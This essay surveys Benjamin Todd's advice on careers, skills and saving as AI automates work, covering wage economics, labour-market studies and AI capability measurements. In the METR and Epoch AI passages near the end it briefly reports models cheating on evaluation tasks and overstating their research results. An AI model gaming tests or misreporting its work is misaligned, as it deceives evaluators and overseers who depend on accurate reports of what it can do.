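# Benjamin Todd's advice on skills and careers as AI automates work

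## From "learn to code" to saving for AGI: Todd's advice up to early 2025

Benjamin Todd writes about careers. He and the philosopher William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their working lives, named after the rough number of hours in a career. Todd ran it for ten years, then turned to writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. In that writing, he advises people to learn the skills that automation makes scarcer, save more, stay flexible and, if possible, work on the risks from AI. The main texts are a December 2024 essay on preparing for AGI, a June 2025 article on keeping one's job, and a May 2026 book.

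80,000 Hours judges a job partly by how it improves a person's later options. Its term for this is career capital, which *80,000 Hours new series on building skills* divides into skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and "runway", meaning savings. Savings count because someone with a year's expenses in the bank can retrain or take a badly paid job that does more good.

### Learning to code

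In the mid-2010s, 80,000 Hours encouraged readers to learn programming. Its *App Academy interview with Buck Shlegeris* (2014) described how he spent a university summer at a coding bootcamp that charged 18% of a graduate's first-year salary instead of tuition. Shlegeris reasoned that if the bootcamp turned out to be a scam, he would lose a $3,000 deposit and the cost of a flight home to Australia. 80,000 Hours' *Case series* on learning to program followed five people who became programmers, some of them "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. It described software engineering as lucrative, with "an unusually low barrier to entry", though one of the five applied to a couple of hundred companies in New York to get one offer, then to 30 or 40 more in San Francisco to get another.

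Next, 80,000 Hours' *Data science (for skill-building & earning to give)* (Duda, 2015) cited a shortage of data science skills, a forecast 18.7% rise in hiring, and average earnings of $115,000 among graduates of one bootcamp.

In *How not to lose your job to AI*, a June 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd wrote that the organisation had told people to learn to code and enter data science "just before demand exploded". The article's figures are consistent with this. A US government survey of employers counted 233,000 data scientists in 2023, up from 192,000 a year earlier, and the number of software developers grew for many years before levelling off in 2024.

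That is good evidence that newcomers could find work, but weaker evidence of foresight. Duda's review drew on two interviews and some reading. 80,000 Hours labelled it a "shallow investigation" and gave the career only its "sometimes recommended" rating. Two years later the advice had changed. In 80,000 Hours' *These skills make you most employable. Coding isn't one*, Todd (2017) ranked skills by the income, satisfaction and automation risk of the jobs that use them. He discussed an oversupply of some technical skills and answered "perhaps" to whether people should learn them. A reader who relied on that article might have given up on programming when the field still had years of growth ahead.

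### Why 2030

By early 2025, Todd thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. In April he published one post making that case and another reviewing expert forecasts. He also went through his reasoning with host Gus Docker in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, which seems to have been recorded around March 2025 and was released that August.

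The argument starts from reasoning models, language models that write out a chain of steps before they answer. Developers can train them by trial and error on problems whose solutions are quick to check, so during 2024 the models improved fastest at mathematics, programming and hard science. AI research needs much the same skills. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, the research workforce might grow a hundredfold, though the supply of chips for experiments would not. Todd thought there was around a 50% chance that such progress would become self-reinforcing.

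Todd based this date on the growth of computing power and the number of human researchers. Both were growing very fast, and he expected that pace to last about four years and then become hard to sustain, somewhere between 2028 and 2032. A leading training run would cost perhaps $10–30 billion in 2028, and the next step up would cost over $100 billion, about a year of Google's profits. Data centres would use about 4% of US electricity in 2028, and another tenfold increase would bring that to 40%. Either AI would start to accelerate its own development within about seven years, or this would take much longer, in which case advice suited to the faster scenario could leave people worse off.

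### The December 2024 essay

In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) had already considered what AGI would mean for private life. On the podcast, he argued that people should plan for the scenarios where planning makes a difference, and can ignore the others unless they make up something like 99% of the probability. He was answering the objection, often summed up as "death or abundance", that either everyone dies or everyone has more than enough, and no household can affect which. He granted that this might be right. His rule works for choosing which scenarios to plan for, but it leaves open how much to give up today, which depends heavily on how likely it is that planning will be useless. A 30% chance of benefit might justify skipping a holiday but not emigrating.

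The first recommendation is to know people who follow AI closely and can judge how good a breakthrough really is when a lab announces one. Todd's example was COVID, when an early warning let Todd move to the countryside in time, while 80,000 Hours published its guidance about a week later than would have been most useful. For daily use, Todd suggested reading a handful of sources in batches and checking forecasting sites instead of headlines. During the invasion of Ukraine, Todd tracked the forecast probability of a nuclear strike on London and ignored the rest of the news. One weakness of this advice is that Todd particularly wanted informants who take the more transformative scenarios seriously, so a reader who follows it will hear a lot of agreement.

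Citizenship is on the list because governments redistribute to their own citizens. If AI makes a few countries enormously rich, citizens of those countries (the United States, or a close ally) would have a claim to some of the wealth. Todd thought that redistribution would probably survive. The US government already taxes about 30% of national income and spends much of it on welfare, and voters with falling wages would be unlikely to leave new trillionaires untaxed. Todd allowed for exceptions if an authoritarian government became entrenched or change came too fast for politics to keep up, and Docker added the case of a single company reaching superintelligence before the state can respond. Todd guessed that a newcomer on a work visa could apply for citizenship in five to seven years. That is optimistic, since US law generally requires five years of permanent residence first, and a work visa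 does not provide that status. Todd was not making the move, and gave laziness and the personal sacrifice as reasons.

Todd's advice on resilience was, by his own account, unoriginal: exercise, time with friends, a good therapist or coach, and regular periods offline. He pictured a time like the first weeks of COVID, but without end. He also liked the idea of living in the countryside, for calm and for some distance from a nuclear or biological attack. The June 2025 article instead recommends living in a large city with many kinds of opportunity, as well as avoiding close ties to a single country, saving more, and investing in mental health. A large city helps someone who loses a job but offers little protection in a pandemic, so where to live depends on which of the two a person fears more. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,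 recommends Todd's essay and says that one of the best things readers can do is help improve humanity's situation as a whole.

Todd's last item of advice was to put off whatever AI will do much better in five years and to start with whatever will be harder to get after AGI, such as a career position or the right to live somewhere. Todd applied this to work by writing about AI first and leaving effective altruism (the movement, close to 80,000 Hours, that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others) for later, since that subject would still be worth writing about if AGI did not come. In an example Todd called controversial, a couple who truly did not mind whether they started a family now or in five years might wait. Few couples are in that position, as Todd said, and many would lose a lot by waiting. Todd's book came out in 2026, though Docker mentioned that Todd had doubted,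 on this reasoning, whether writing it still made sense.

### Saving, and what to do with the money

Most people live on wages. If AI does their work for less, wages may rise for a while and then fall, leaving people to rely on income from property or the state. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how wages could fall. AI workers can be copied quickly, but much physical capital is slow to build (doubling the US railroad network would be a monumental job). With vastly more labour and barely more capital, each extra worker adds little to output, and pay drops towards that small amount. The income goes to the owners of whatever is scarce. Saving makes a person an owner on a small scale, and the June 2025 article gives this reason for saving when it notes in a parenthesis that people with savings depend less on government redistribution.

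Todd named no savings rate. Docker introduced the advice as saving as much as one can, and the June article says only to save more than one otherwise would. Todd did argue against spending everything before the world changes, because spending 20% more each year for five years buys an extra holiday or so but leaves one without a pension if AGI doesn't arrive.

Todd said that one can model this with Merton's portfolio problem, a standard financial model of how much of one's wealth to consume each year. Suppose there is a constant yearly chance *h* that money stops being useful. The simplest version of the model adds this chance to the rate at which the person discounts the future. The person should then raise yearly spending by *h*/γ of total wealth, where γ measures how fast the value of extra money falls as one gets richer. With *h* at 5% and γ at 3, that comes to about 1.7% of wealth a year.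 Todd's own figure was 1% or 2% more than normal. So even a fairly high chance that money becomes useless justifies only a modest increase in spending. This version also leaves out wages, and someone whose future salary may vanish is poorer than they look today, which is a reason to spend less.

Todd's second argument for saving is that building the data centres, chips and robots for an AI economy would set off an investment boom in which capital is scarce, and money invested beforehand might grow a hundredfold. But with returns that high, even small savings would be enough for a comfortable life, so the case for saving more depends on there being something worth buying with a fortune. Todd recognised this, and said the key question is whether more money stops helping a person achieve their goals beyond some level of wealth. Todd's example was life extension, which no one can buy today and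 many people would want as much of as they could get.

Todd distinguished two kinds of land as investments. The value of rural land would depend on how much sunlight it gets and whether someone could build robot factories there, while a house in central Paris would be a luxury good in fixed supply. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* disputes the idea that only employees of AI companies will prosper. Those employees mostly have stock, and outsiders can buy Google, or hold Amazon and Microsoft for their indirect stakes in other AI companies, though the post advises against putting everything there.

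An AI-generated abstract of Todd's essay also lists long-term debt at a fixed rate. A borrower who locks in today's rate gains if rates later jump. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* models such a jump. In the model, households expect wealth to determine who controls AI labour, so they compete to accumulate it, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. A mortgage fixed beforehand would then be very cheap, but the borrower would still have to make the monthly payments even if they lost their salary.

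### Would the money matter?

A commenter on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that money will mean much after AGI. They argued that as goods become abundant, people will be limited more by time than by money, as billionaires already are, and the average person will need less money to be satisfied. The commenter added that governments might restrict what capital can do, and that most people prefer certainty, which favours spending on experiences now.

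The best-known reply is *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which argues that money will stay useful when AI replaces labour, while states and companies will have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer need. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises a related worry, that growth could be spectacular while everyone's relative position stays roughly the same. Neither essay offers a savings plan. In a comment under the first, its author said they weren't really interested in whether individuals should save. The essay is about humans losing leverage, which some people saving more would not restore.

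A related doubt is whether saving more would make much difference. Suppose one person reaches AGI with $100,000 and another with $300,000. If goods have become abundant, the two will live in much the same way. Todd suggested that invested money might grow a hundredfold, but the smaller sum would grow too, so the objection still holds for anyone who only wants to live well. It is much weaker for the years before goods become abundant. Astral Codex Ten doubts that there will be a "permanent underclass" but still thinks savings are worth having, because many people might go through a temporary period of hardship that outlasts their money. An extra $200,000 would matter a great deal to someone laid off two years before any new welfare scheme begins. This is the strongest reason to save, and it doesn't depend on hundredfold returns or life extension.

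Money saved for AGI might also do more good if donated. On 21 December 2024, the day before the essay on personal preparation, Todd published a post about good funding opportunities in AI safety, where donations had not kept pace with the field's growth. A reader could not use the same money to follow both pieces of advice. In the forum thread *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, one contributor conceded that donating to reduce existential risk might be the most altruistic choice, but saw no harm in also being well placed in a world where money still matters. That is a weak defence of large savings for someone whose main aim is to help others, because an investment that pays off after AGI arrives can't help make its arrival safer. Savings that cover a year or so of expenses are easier to defend, because they let a person leave a job for more useful work. Beyond that amount,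 donating looks better than saving.

### If AGI comes late

Todd's essay presents its measures as worth taking even if AGI is not imminent. This is clearly true of several: extra savings can fund retirement, and friends, exercise and well-informed acquaintances are valuable anyway. The others are riskier. A concentrated holding of AI shares can fall by half in an ordinary crash. Someone who took on a large fixed-rate mortgage in the hope of a boom pays interest for decades even if none comes, and someone who emigrated for a passport may have spent years far from family for something that is only a convenience. Todd's test for postponing something is whether it can be done later with little loss. This works for a writing project but is least reliable for having children, because waiting five years to see whether a forecast comes true can by itself determine whether someone has them.

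## June 2025: why automation might raise wages before lowering them

Saving is a hedge against wages collapsing, but most of Todd's June 2025 article for 80,000 Hours is about the years before that, when he expects average pay to rise. He argues that when a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people who did it by hand can no longer charge much for it. But most products need many tasks done together. Once some of them cost almost nothing, the tasks that still need a person become the bottleneck on production, and the people who can do them earn more.

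The number of people in the job can also grow, if customers buy a lot more when the price falls. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that power looms removed 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century, but factories still ended up employing more weavers. Because each yard took a fiftieth of the work, output must have grown more than fiftyfold. Job growth like this eventually ends, because people have enough cloth and machines take over more of the remaining work. By 2011 the US textile industry employed only 16,000 people, down from hundreds of thousands, according to 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a chapter of Todd's 2026 book.

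Todd adds that automation makes society richer, which creates work elsewhere. Most people once farmed. In rich countries only a couple of percent do now, and incomes are around 100 times higher. Epoch AI estimated that people could do about a third of work tasks remotely, and that automating them all would make GDP two to ten times larger. Todd thinks wages for the remaining tasks would probably rise by about as much.

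### Bank tellers

Todd's main example is the ATM. As ATMs spread through US banks from the mid-1990s, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose for two decades. To offset the drop in tellers per branch, the number of branches had to grow by about 62% (21 divided by 13 is 1.62).

It doesn't seem to have grown that much. Bessen reports that the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose 43%. At those rates, 100 branches with 2,000 tellers would have become 143 branches with 1,859, or 7% fewer tellers. Even over the longer period from 1984 to 2008, the Cato Institute's count of commercial bank offices rose only 57%, from 57,227 to 90,117.

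Yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, according to Econlife, a blog drawing on Bessen's work. Bessen later calculated in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) that full-time-equivalent teller employment had grown 2% a year since 2000.

The most likely explanation is that the figures per branch count all employees, not just tellers. *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008) reports the same fall from 20 to 13 over the same years, but for all employees of a commercial bank branch, estimated roughly from census size bands. Some of the lost jobs may have been those of managers and clerks. If so, these figures don't show how far tellers per branch fell, or how many new branches it would have taken to make up for it.

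It is also unclear how much ATMs contributed to the growth in branches, because states were loosening their limits on branching too. Only 14 states allowed statewide branching in the mid-1970s, and all but five did by 1990. The Becker Friedman Institute (2024) credits deregulation with a 50% rise in branches over 40 years. Hannan and Hanweck compared over 2,000 local markets and found a smaller effect. Lifting a state's limits was associated with about 10% more branches in cities and 5% more in rural areas. They also found that many new bank branches had replaced those of savings associations. Between 1988 and 2006, commercial bank branches increased 39%, but bank and savings association branches combined increased only 12%.

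Between 1988 and 2005, the US population grew 21% and total real income 66%. Applying Hannan and Hanweck's estimates to that growth gives about 17% more branches at the rural rates and 38% at the urban ones, both above the actual 12%. So population and income can account for the whole increase without ATMs. This calculation is rough, and their method can't detect an effect that ATMs had everywhere at once, but the best-known example of the bottleneck argument now looks weak. It still shows that a job can survive for decades after a machine takes over its most visible task. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling services to customers.

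Todd dates the peak in teller employment to 2008 and blames the decline that followed on online banking, which let customers avoid the branch altogether. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) describes branch numbers as shrinking rapidly after almost half a century of growth. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, meant to reassure readers by writing that AI and jobs were "still in an ATM phase", but teller employment fell once that phase ended.

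### What happens when the last task goes

Todd then asks whether the same rise and fall could happen to human workers as a whole. He takes his numbers from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could spread through the world economy. Users choose how much computing power it would take to automate every task, and how far below that level automation starts to take off. Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better software. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research. Running AI also takes compute, so the number of "digital workers" on a task depends on both the supply of chips and what AI can do.

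In the model run that the book chapter describes, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Wages rise tenfold by about 2037 and then crash to zero. The rise averages 23% a year for eleven years, compared with a few percent in a good year in a rich country. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages instead keep rising indefinitely.

A small example shows why the last 1% matters so much. Suppose one unit of a product takes 100 different tasks of an hour each, and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. There are 100 workers, who can all do any task. Machines are plentiful for every task that can be automated, and an hour's pay equals what an extra hour of human work adds to output.

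| Tasks machines can do | Units produced per hour | Units added by an extra hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | Depends on the number of machines | 0.01 |

With 99 tasks automated, all 100 people work on the remaining one, and each earns 100 times as much as before. Once machines can do that task too, a person's work is worth no more than that of one extra machine, and pay falls by 99%.

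The example is exaggerated, because real businesses can partly work around a missing task, as they can in GATE. It also depends on everyone being able to move to the last task. If each worker can do only their original task, one person earns a whole unit per hour and the other 99 earn nothing, so average pay is still 0.01, the same as before automation. By default, GATE lets workers move freely between tasks, which its developers describe as relatively aggressive. They also offer the opposite extreme, a setting in which workers can't move at all. GATE leaves out new kinds of task that might appear, and a single planner makes all its investment decisions, without the frictions of real markets.

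In a footnote, Todd raises another problem with the 1% scenario. If human work slows down an otherwise automated economy, everyone has a huge incentive to get rid of it. His example is a court where AI could decide cases faster, more cheaply and more impartially than a human judge. A law might require a human judge anyway, but such laws would cost everyone else more as pay for the last human tasks rose.

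### Why full automation might not lower wages

In the last row of the table, pay returns to where it started rather than falling to zero. The economist Philip Trammell, whose analysis Todd links to, explains how this could happen. He defines full automation as machines being able to make everything people like to consume, at a lower cost than people's current wages for the same work. Output would then soar while the share of it paid as wages shrank. Total wages are output multiplied by that share, so they could rise or fall.

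To model machines and people as perfect substitutes, Trammell writes output as *Y = AK + BL*, where *K* is the stock of machines and other capital, *L* is labour, and *A* and *B* measure how productive each is. An extra worker adds *B* to output, however many robots there are. The usual objection is that nobody would pay a decent wage if a robot could do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell answers that power plant owners will charge a lot for a kilowatt-hour that can produce that much. If people and machines even slightly complement each other, wages rise.

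Wages do fall when enough robots are using limited land and minerals, because each extra worker or robot then adds less to output. In Trammell's simplest version, output is the square root of *AK + BL*, so pay falls as machines multiply. The crash in GATE probably has a similar cause, since its production also needs physical capital and can include a fixed resource such as land.

Pay can also fall without crowding. Trammell describes an economy with two kinds of production, one fully automated and one in which people work with tools. As the automated kind becomes more productive, investors move their money into it and leave workers with worse equipment. Wages fall towards zero unless the technology that helps people improves fast enough to compensate.

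Trammell doubts that crowding matters much at present, because natural resources account for a small share of total income. But he is judging an economy not too different from today's, and a tenfold rise in output would change a great deal. One commenter, who had previously argued that wages could fall below subsistence, accepted the conditions and thought them fairly plausible. Trammell guesses that even if wages hold up, most people would eventually live mainly on investments or redistribution.

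Todd does not predict the crash in wages, and his advice to learn skills whose value is rising now applies whether or not full automation arrives. The advice does depend on wages for those skills rising during partial automation, and on readers being able to move into them.

### Evidence from jobs and pay

Radiology has so far fit Todd's argument. US employment of radiologists rose from 29,530 in 2021 to 31,960 in 2023, although software can read many scans. Radiologists were still needed for the rest of their work. The 2026 chapter cites a study of 14 radiologists in Vancouver, which found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

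People starting their careers seem to have fared worse. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare workers by age and by their occupation's exposure to AI. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to less exposed ones, even allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations did much better. Pay hardly changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by employing fewer young people. The declines were largest where AI tended to replace work rather than assist with it.

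Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and linked the answers to official records. They found that using chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The two findings are compatible, because the average effect across all ages can be close to zero even if the youngest workers lose out, and a survey of people with jobs excludes anyone whom no firm hired. Both studies cover AI systems far weaker than those of late 2026, so neither is strong evidence of how current agents are affecting employment.

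Some occupations may already be on the falling part of Todd's curve. In June 2025, Todd wrote for 80,000 Hours that employment was falling sharply for call centre workers, secretaries, cashiers and animators, among others. Todd suggested only that AI might be helping to continue long-term trends, so these declines are weak evidence of AI's own effect. One analysis Todd cites found that AI had reduced demand for translators, but their total employment was still up, perhaps because the economy had grown.

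### Whose wages rise?

Todd's argument is reassuring about workers on average, but he says that automation can be very disruptive for those whose jobs it takes over. *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) presents a model in which automation lowers the pay of the type of worker it displaces, while higher productivity pushes wages up. The gains from higher productivity can easily go to people other than the displaced workers.

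Textiles, one of Todd's examples, show how long that can last. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, but weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, and automation pushed workers into unhealthy factories under close surveillance. Bessen points out that weavers' relative pay rose sharply in the late nineteenth century, but this was too late to help people who were weaving in 1820.

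More jobs don't guarantee better pay, either. According to the 2026 chapter, ride-hailing apps tripled the number of taxi drivers but cut their earnings by about 20%, because the apps made the job easier to enter. Bessen also found uneven gains in US data since 1980. Employment grew about 1.7% a year faster in occupations that used computers, but much of that growth came at the expense of other occupations. After those losses, the net gain was only 0.45% a year, with well-paid jobs growing and badly paid ones shrinking. Pay also became more unequal within occupations, probably because only some workers learned the new skills.

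The same thing may now be happening by age. Todd reports in his chapter signs that companies are hiring fewer of the most junior software engineers, while senior employment and average wages are up. That fits the bottleneck argument, since experienced engineers do more of the work that AI can't yet do. It is bad news for a 22-year-old, who loses income now and gets higher pay later only if some company provides the experience first.

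### The case for slower change

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argued that no single breakthrough in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution. But he points out that past technologies such as electricity changed the economy only after they had been turned into useful products and people had adopted them. He allows that AI improving itself could break this pattern, but he isn't very worried about that.

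Neil Thompson, who directs MIT's FutureTech research group, made a similar argument when he spoke to Ben Lorica (2026) for *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*. Thompson expects AI to affect most occupations gradually, because companies adopt it well after it becomes capable and the fixed costs of deploying it favour large firms. This would lengthen the period of partial automation, when Todd expects skilled people to do well.

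Narayanan also thinks people can lose a lot by preparing for the wrong future. Someone convinced that AI will soon replace all work might rush to get rich before their skills become worthless. If AI makes people more productive instead, they will have wasted perhaps the best years in history for learning to use it. Todd expects much faster change than Narayanan does but also puts skills first, so a reader unsure whose forecast is right can still choose what to learn.

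Slow adoption gives an employed lawyer or accountant years to adapt, but it helps a graduate looking for a first job much less, because a firm can stop hiring juniors long before it has worked out how to reorganise everyone else's work.

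## June 2025: the skills Todd recommended, and how the choices have held up

In his June 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd focuses on skills more than job titles. He argues that a skill is likely to gain value if AI does it badly, if people need it to put AI to use, if it produces something people would buy much more of at a lower price (elastic demand), or if other workers are slow to learn it (inelastic labour supply). Todd looked for skills that meet at least two of these four conditions, and ideally all of them.

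Someone who files one tax return a year will still file one if AI halves the cost, so cheaper filing creates no extra work. But when Uber made taxis cheaper, people took many more rides. Restaurant servers should be in demand as people get richer and eat out more, and diners may prefer a human. But many people can learn the job quickly, so Todd expects its pay to rise only in line with the economy. A Neapolitan tailor from a long line of tailors has skills that are hard to copy, but better AI doesn't increase the need for tailors. A construction worker who retrains as a data-centre electrician does well on every test. Todd didn't score the examples one by one, so some entries in this table are inferences.

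| Skill | AI does it badly | Needed to deploy AI | People would buy much more | Slow for others to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing tax returns | No | No | No | Partly |
| Serving in a fancy restaurant | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bespoke tailoring | Yes | No | Perhaps, as a luxury | Yes |
| Data-centre electrical work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Directing AI agents | Yes, for now | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

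The rule of two looks too lenient. The server and the tailor both pass at least two tests, yet Todd expects their pay only to keep up with everyone else's. Programming arguably also passes two, since demand for software is elastic and the skill used to take years to learn, but Todd puts it among the uncertain skills. The first test matters most because if AI can do the work cheaply, extra demand mainly benefits whoever runs the AI.

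Directing AI agents is weakest on the last test. Todd's most important practical advice was to learn to use AI on real problems, which he says anyone can do by trying the latest tools at work. If so, many people will, and starting early will give only a temporary advantage.

### Why Todd expected messy work to resist AI

Language models first learn to predict text from the internet, which makes them good at tasks that resemble it. These include much of medical diagnosis, therapy and programming, which people take years to learn. The internet has no comparable record of physical movement, and collecting one would take huge numbers of real robots.

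Developers then use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well for proofs and programs but is much harder to apply to building a company, where few decisions have an obviously correct answer and success takes years to measure. There is also no large dataset of every step entrepreneurs take.

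Todd called such work "long-horizon" and "messy", meaning that it lacks clear instructions and measurable outcomes. In June 2025, models played Pokémon worse than most seven-year-olds. They couldn't get a set of shelves installed in an office, which involves hiring someone and checking the work. Even in software, their best field, they could manage only tasks of about an hour.

Todd hedged this forecast heavily. He said AI was also improving at messy tasks and might soon overtake most people at them, or the hardest of these tasks might remain out of reach for decades. He also said a new kind of AI, or faster progress, could invalidate the whole assessment.

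### From one-hour tasks to a week's work

The one-hour figure matches a measure that the AI testing nonprofit METR had introduced a few months earlier. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's time horizon.

Horizons soon grew faster than specialists expected. In January 2026, when the record on software tasks was around five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), by then working at METR, called the forecast much too conservative.

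The measurements were becoming unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated on some tasks, and its horizon was 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*) writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. A work week is roughly forty times Todd's figure of one hour from 17 months earlier.

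The exact multiple is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3 but would barely change the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The growth since June 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so it is not an artifact of the scale.

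Progress has been slower on messy work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The record inside AI companies is similar. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models). They therefore succeeded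 about half the time on research tasks far shorter than a work week.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a starker comparison between an extrapolation of METR's chart and OpenAI's internal figure. The extrapolation implies that the best models should have managed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time by September. OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. The 26.7-hour figure is an estimate, and some real requests may be impossible for anyone, so the true gap could be much smaller. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, which usually draws on knowledge of earlier conversations and existing code. Agents do substantially worse when people grade their work as a whole than when automatic checks grade it.

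Of Todd's two reasons to expect AI to struggle with a task, messiness and length, only messiness has held up. A month-long project with a clear specification and automatic tests now looks easier to automate than an afternoon spent working out what a client wants.

The acceleration that Todd warned about may also have begun. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and now double more than three times a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also looked at revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 to date. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, made up more of the total.

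### Research taste and new ideas

Todd expected research taste and novel conceptual insights to be among the last things AI would automate. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results, which is one part of research taste. They set eight open-ended problems in AI development. The model proposed the experiments and a separate coding agent ran them, so the model's programming ability made little difference. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If the expert took 40 hours of computing time and a model reached the same score in 20, the model would count as twice as efficient.

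Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the humans. These results are a serious problem for Todd's forecast, because experimental design is a large part of what young researchers spend years learning.

The problems did come with a quick, clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see their scores. The test also doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a genuinely new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

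In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked AI models to rank experiments before anyone ran them. Six models proposed 415 experiments based on seven papers about language processing, and AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' top choices more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the first experiment each model wrote.

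AI has exceeded Todd's expectations most in mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge released the proof in November 2026 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that year an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. Todd had allowed that AI might make original contributions by brute force, but he expected conceptual work to be especially hard to automate, and in mathematics, at least, originality did not protect such work once a computer could check the answer.

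Two other tests went worse for AI. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

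Epoch AI's task had a measurable goal, so a clear score isn't always enough. One likely difference is that each attempt at a training method uses expensive computing time, while a computer can check a proof cheaply.

### The six groups of skills

Todd's first group of skills involves using AI to solve real problems. It includes knowing the weak spots of current models, writing clear specifications, designing teams of AI agents with error checks, understanding users and taking responsibility for the result. Todd argues that people who can direct AI get more done as it improves, and that the messy parts left over become the bottleneck. Some of these skills now look less secure, because in TasteVal, Opus 5.5 directed another agent itself, writing the instructions, reading the reports and deciding what to try next. Understanding users and deciding what is worth doing seem safer than writing specifications.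 The group is still a good place to start, because it takes little to start and most people can practise in their current job.

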